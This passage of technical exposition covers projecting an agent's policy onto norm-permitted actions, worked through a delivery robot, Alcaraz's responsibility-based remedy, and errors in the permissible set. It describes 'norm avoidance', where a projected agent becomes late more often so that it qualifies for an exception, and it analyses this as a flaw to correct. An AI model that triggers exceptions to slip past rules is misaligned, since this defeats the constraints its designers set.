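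Projection can't detect this, because each action is permissible in the situation where the agent takes it. Stepwise projection adds no new incentive to trigger exceptions, although the base policy may already trigger them. Whole-sequence projection can itself cause norm avoidance. Suppose robots may use the park only when they are late, and the base policy makes the robot late on 10% of deliveries by dawdling at the depot. A punctual robot complies with probability 0.5, and a late one always complies. The compliant runs have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55, so the projected policy makes the robot late on 0.1/0.55, or 18%, of deliveries. Lateness increases even though no one rewarded it, because a late robot can keep more of the base policy's behavior. If punctual robots could use only the road, the projected policy would make the robot late on 69% of deliveries.

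Alcaraz's remedy is to consider who caused the exception. An agent is responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely. The agent's first priority is to minimise violations, its second is to avoid taking advantage of exceptions it is responsible for, and its third is to maximise reward. A more elaborate version allows the agent to use an exception that it triggered while pursuing another legitimate goal. For instance, a household might give energy to its neighbours and thereby become entitled to buy more.

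Alcaraz compared these methods in six small environments without randomness. Maximising reward alone produced the intended behaviour in one environment, the basic ranking did so in four, and the elaborate version did so in all six. The environments cover the combinations of conditions that Alcaraz used to define the problem, so they illustrate how the methods work but don't show how well the methods would do in a large or unpredictable setting. The elaborate version also requires the designer to specify which situations count as goals.

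The delivery robot could use a similar rule. If the city treats a robot that chose to be late as punctual, both kinds of robot comply with probability 0.5, and the share of late deliveries stays at 10%. The situation must then include the reason the robot is late. A designer who can't include this reason can fix the share of late departures at its original value and project only the choice of route.

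#### Errors in the permissible set

A program enforces a permissible set exactly, even when the set is wrong. If a clerk forgets to enter the closure of the park, the robot keeps using the park for half of its deliveries, and the divergence is zero. If the clerk marks the road as closed by mistake, the robot loses its safest route, but the divergence is only 0.05 nats. An alarm that responds to large divergences would catch a mistaken ban on common actions, but it would miss both errors.

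Such mistakes are likely if a program reads the rules from ordinary text. In the reinsurance tests, even the best configuration had an interpretation error of 0.10 on synthetic treaties whose correct interpretation the researcher knew.

When the designer knows that a rule is uncertain, a cost limit can account for this. Suppose the robot's map gives a 20% chance that the park is closed today, and the city accepts a 1% chance of a violation per delivery. The park then has a cost of 0.2, the other routes cost zero, and the limit is 0.01. The projected policy uses the park for 5% of deliveries and divides the rest in the usual proportions, with a divergence of 0.49 nats. This works only if the 20% estimate is reasonable, and it does not account for errors that no one suspects.

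Keeping the rules separate from the policy makes errors easier to correct once someone notices them. Tummala and Inclezan label every rule, so their program can list which rules a plan breaks and how many points each one adds. An engineer could use the same labels to find which rule to correct before projecting the base policy again.
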